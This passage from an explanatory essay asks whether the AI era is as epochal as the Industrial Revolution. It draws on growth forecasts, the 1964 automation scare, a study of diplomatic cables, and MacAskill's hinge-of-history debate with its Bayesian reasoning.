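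Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and the estimate covers one company's research, not the economy. The group had also overestimated the pace of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

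If the forecast about AI researchers comes true, it will largely meet Moll and Imas's assumption about research, but the effect on GDP will also depend on how widely hospitals, building sites and government offices adopt AI.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasise that difficulty most in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their argument fits single-digit growth in 2030 much better than it fits Clark's $44 trillion, since few institutions reorganise themselves in four years.

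The data so far don't support forecasts of explosive growth, though it is early. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators of a transformation at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster, and on 1 July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of one. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) expects AI to raise growth in the near term mainly through investment, with larger productivity gains coming later, if at all. By 2030 it should be much easier to tell which forecasts are right. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027 and American growth is still below 5% three years later, Kapoor and his co-authors will have been right about what determines how quickly AI raises growth.

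## Can people tell that they are living through an epochal period?

People can miss an epochal change while living through it, or see one that isn't there. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo wrote during the Industrial Revolution, yet all three expected growth to run into a limit. In 1964 a group of prominent Americans announced that automation would soon make much human work unnecessary, but it did not. A study of nearly two million American diplomatic cables found that contemporaries had some sense of what would matter, but that historians later ignored most of what those contemporaries had rated highly.

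### What the economists missed

In the 1790s people in Britain knew that France was having a revolution. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, thinks the man in the street would have been astonished to learn that he was living through another one. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were just as unaware of it, and they had an argument that it could not happen:

1. All production needs labour, capital and land.
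2. Labour and capital can grow, but the supply of land is fixed.
3. A growing economy needs more food, more pasture for sheep and more woodland to make charcoal for smelting iron, and all of these compete for the same land.
4. Farmers therefore have to use poorer land or work the good land harder, so each extra worker and each extra pound of capital adds less.
5. Profits fall until investors stop investing, and growth ends.

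Better methods could delay this but not prevent it. Ricardo blamed "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

This was a reasonable reading of the past, because earlier spurts of growth had ended. The economists missed the importance of coal, which supplied heat and power from very little land, but they also had little evidence of lasting growth. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, before steam had made much difference to the economy, and output per worker was still growing slowly when Ricardo died in 1823. In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley defines the Industrial Revolution by growth fast enough to double output every half-century or less, and nobody in 1800 could have known that such growth would last.

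Some people living through the Industrial Revolution saw that a new age had begun. Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, wrote in 1815 that the spread of manufacturing was giving the British a new character. In 1829 the essayist Thomas Carlyle called his time "the Mechanical Age". Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that an industrial revolution had transformed English society and that the world was only beginning to recognise its importance. All three wrote about how people worked and lived, which was changing much faster than national income.

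But we remember these writers partly because they turned out to be right. Engels also predicted a violent uprising of English workers, which never came.

### How the revolution got its name

French writers of the 1820s were the first to speak of a *révolution industrielle* in Britain, which they compared with their own political revolution, according to *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, a guide for schools. Engels used the term in German, in a book that did not appear in English until 1887. John Stuart Mill had used it in English in 1848, but the historian Arnold Toynbee made it popular in lectures published just after his death in 1883 (Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Industrial Revolution*). The period it describes had ended about forty years earlier.

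AI got its label much sooner. *The Unfolding of a New Era* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports that the phrases "age of AI" and "era of AI" hardly appeared in books for 200 years and then suddenly became common. This is weak evidence that the period is epochal, because journalists were just as quick to announce the atomic age and the space age. Historians also use such labels freely. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that nearly everyone born in the West since shortly after 1400 has lived through a period that historians credibly call a revolution.

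### The automation scare of 1964

On 22 March 1964 the chemist Linus Pauling and 34 others, writing as the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. They saw revolutions under way in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They wrote that cybernation would bring "almost unlimited productive capacity" and need "progressively less human labor" (quoted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*). They thought the new era would differ from the industrial era as much as the industrial era had differed from the agricultural. In 2016 Karnofsky used nearly the same comparison for AI.

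A magazine article of the time, reproduced in CESJ (2012), called the authors "far-out thinkers" but reported their warning that a job crisis was imminent and that the system of work and wages was "no longer viable". Others shared such worries. In December the engineer Simon Ramo wrote in Caltech's magazine of an "enormous mismatch between technological acceleration and social lag". That July a Senate subcommittee held hearings on a national commission on automation (U.S. Senate, *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964). Congress then set up the commission, which concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

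The commission was right. American unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and the number of people with jobs has since more than doubled.

The upheaval that Pauling and his co-authors described was real. American productivity growth and occupational churn were both unusually high in the 1960s. But they were wrong to think that people who left one kind of work would find no other. Because they called the crisis imminent, its failure to arrive soon afterwards counts against their forecast. Defending them as merely early would mean dropping that deadline, and the forecast could then never be proved wrong.

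The 1964 forecast also overestimated computers. A computer then could run a payroll or help control a refinery, but it couldn't answer a customer's letter, so office and service jobs were mostly safe from it. Those jobs are much less safe from AI in 2026, so the forecast's failure is a poor reason to dismiss similar forecasts now.

### Two million diplomatic cables

These examples can't show how often people are right, because someone else could choose different ones. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to now could not say how important an event will prove to be, because that depends on later events. The chronicler could not have seen the significance of the storming of the Bastille on the day it happened without foreseeing the French Revolution and how it changed people's ideas of who should rule.

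Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Predicting history*, using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them for the official record of American foreign policy. To measure how important each cable had seemed at the time, the researchers used 22 pieces of information attached to it, such as how secret it was and whether the sender had marked it for the president. Two historians decided how much each piece of information should count.

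The researchers also built a computer model to approximate Danto's chronicler. They used the cables of 1973 to 1978 to train it to learn which subjects and labels historians had later chosen, then had it pick out the important cables of 1979. Historians had chosen 168 of that year's approximately 322,000 cables.

| | Contemporary ratings | Computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables rated as historic | 770 | 200 |
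| Of these, chosen by historians | 17 (2%) | 27 (14%) |
| Historians' choices missed | 151 of 168 | 141 of 168 |

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". Across all seven years, the cables that had seemed most important were only four percentage points more likely to enter the record than those that had seemed least important.

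But the contemporary ratings were more informative than this suggests. In 1979, about 10% of the cables that historians later chose were rated highly, compared with 0.23% of the others, so a historic cable was about 43 times more likely to get a high rating. Most highly rated cables still turned out to be unimportant because only one in every 1,900 cables was historic.

The test is also harsh in some ways. Of the model's 173 wrong picks, 83 were about the same subjects as its correct picks, and the historians may have wanted only one or two cables on each subject. Judging an event is also probably easier than judging a document. Eight of the ten cables with the highest contemporary ratings concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution.

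The model also missed cables that historians chose. One that it ranked near the bottom was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and looked like routine administration. Historians chose it because gay rights later became far more important to the public and to scholars, a change nobody could have foreseen from the cables of 1979.

### Is this the most influential time ever?

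The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is very unlikely. He relies on Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose one decade in a hundred is epochal, which puts the odds for this decade at 1 to 99. If what we see around us is 50 times more likely in an epochal decade than in an ordinary one, the odds become 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. Even evidence this strong leaves the claim more likely false than true, because epochal decades are rare. Most highly rated cables were unimportant for the same reason, since important cables were rare too.

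MacAskill starts from a much lower probability. He asks whether people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, and we have no reason to think ourselves special, the chance is 1 in 100 million. To raise that to 1 in 10, the evidence would have to be about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. In a medical trial that is barely statistically significant, the evidence is about three times more likely if the result is true.

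MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy". If a supposedly shuffled pack of cards is dealt in perfect order, the best explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if an argument concludes that we are the most important people in history, the best explanation may be that the argument contains a mistake. An earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), lists times when people could have thought the same about themselves, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and both world wars.

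In the third century BCE, the Chinese minister Li Si recognised a turning point in his own time, though he probably overstated its importance. He urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unite China, and emperors ruled there for most of the next two thousand years. MacAskill cites Li Si as a case of someone overrating his own time, but the example supports his argument less than he intends.

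MacAskill's critics mostly object to his starting odds. Replying to the 2019 version, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that earlier centuries should get higher odds of being the decisive one than later centuries, because some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out this century, no later century can be decisive. Ord preferred a rule that if something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is roughly 1/n, or half that. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. Ord would rather count lives than years, and he estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises his figure to 5% or 2.5%.

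MacAskill answered that such a rule gives strange results elsewhere. By one version of it, the first person should have given herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. The answer also depends on whether one counts from the first humans, the first mammals or the first factories. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one later. He found it more suspicious that MacAskill's method almost rules out human extinction in the next century before anyone has looked at the evidence.

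Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds a different problem. MacAskill assumes that humanity has a vast future, but many people who think this time is decisive think so because they fear humanity will soon go extinct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, anyone alive has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the overall probability, which is more than a thousand times MacAskill's 1 in 100 million.

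Reasonable starting odds range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 million, and the conclusion depends mostly on the choice among them. MacAskill's argument is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who is certain, but it can't show that the claim is false.

### A claim that needs less evidence

The claim that a decade is as important as the Industrial Revolution is much weaker than the claim that it is the most important ever, and it avoids most of the dispute. A longer future lowers the chance that a generation is the most influential, because there are more generations to compare it with. It doesn't lower the chance that the generation is living through a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, since any number of periods can qualify.

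MacAskill also defines "influential" more narrowly than most people would. In his sense, how influential a time is depends on how much good a person could expect to do then with a given amount of money or effort, which in turn depends on what people know. A mill owner in 1780 lived at a turning point in history but had no idea how to affect its outcome, so by this definition he may have had little influence.

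The starting odds still matter. The thousand years before this century included one Industrial Revolution, so if we count it as a single epochal decade, the odds are 1 in 100. But it lasted eight decades, and counting them all gives 8 in 100. If we go back 10,000 years, to early farming, and count only one epochal decade, the odds are 1 in 1,000, though in most of those decades there were far fewer people to invent anything. The table shows the probability that a decade is epochal given weaker or stronger evidence.

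| Starting odds | Evidence 10 times likelier | Evidence 50 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 34% |
| 8 in 100 | 47% | 81% |

If every epochal decade produces a certain kind of evidence and only one ordinary decade in fifty does, that evidence is 50 times more likely in an epochal decade. The 1964 scare suggests that false alarms are more common than that. If one ordinary decade in ten produces equally convincing signs, they are only 10 times more likely in an epochal decade. But the signs in 1964 were mostly predictions, while AI has already solved famous problems that people had failed to solve for generations, which is much rarer than a prediction.

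People can also easily count the same evidence twice. If two independent signs are each seven times as likely in an epochal decade as in an ordinary one, together they multiply the odds that the decade is epochal by 49. But AI's results in mathematics and programming come largely from the same models, and the same results have persuaded many of the experts who expect great changes, so these signs are not independent.

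MacAskill thinks the best argument that the present is unusual is that economic growth cannot continue at modern rates for very long. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would reach 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. We must therefore be living in a brief and exceptional phase. But this phase has already lasted two centuries and could last several more, so the argument gives little reason to single out the 2020s.

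### Does the comparison itself mislead?

All these odds rely on the past as a guide. Tooze thinks this is dangerous because people pick parallels with reassuring endings, and he doubts that anyone would invoke them so lightly if they ended in nightmares. Earlier in 2026, in *What times are these?*, he described feeling like "the mad uncle in the attic" on a Berlin panel about crisis and transformation, while sensible people offered old promises such as municipal socialism.

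His main example in October was the Manhattan Project. People often compare the AI race to it, but he thinks they overlook how the two are funded. The American government could have wound down the Manhattan Project without causing a stock market crash, whereas AI now depends on private investors and debt. Someone who relied on the comparison would therefore underestimate how hard the AI race is to stop.

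The Industrial Revolution is less comforting than Tooze's examples, since people also cite it to warn of decades of low wages. Sarah O'Connor writes in the Financial Times that arguments about the past are often really arguments about the future. If so, people may be choosing historical examples that fit what they already believe.

Doing without precedents would probably be worse, however. In *AI is Going to Change Everything (Even if You Lose Money)*, Chen recalls that promoters of supersonic airliners, the Segway scooter and blockchain expected far too much of them, and concludes that we should reason from history because prediction is so unreliable. Precedents also show what to look for. Without the example of the hand spinners, few people would think to ask whether the new jobs are in the same places as the lost ones. Even Tooze found what is unusual about AI's finances by comparing it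 with the Manhattan Project.

Smith, Malthus and Ricardo are the best support for Tooze's view, because precedent supported their conclusions and still misled them. Pauling and his co-authors made the opposite mistake by announcing a break with the past that did not come. Asking what had caused the old pattern, and whether new technology was removing that cause, would have helped in both cases. Land had limited growth, but coal was already beginning to loosen that limit in Ricardo's lifetime. Workers displaced by machines had always found other jobs because there was plenty of work machines couldn't do, and this was still true in 1964.
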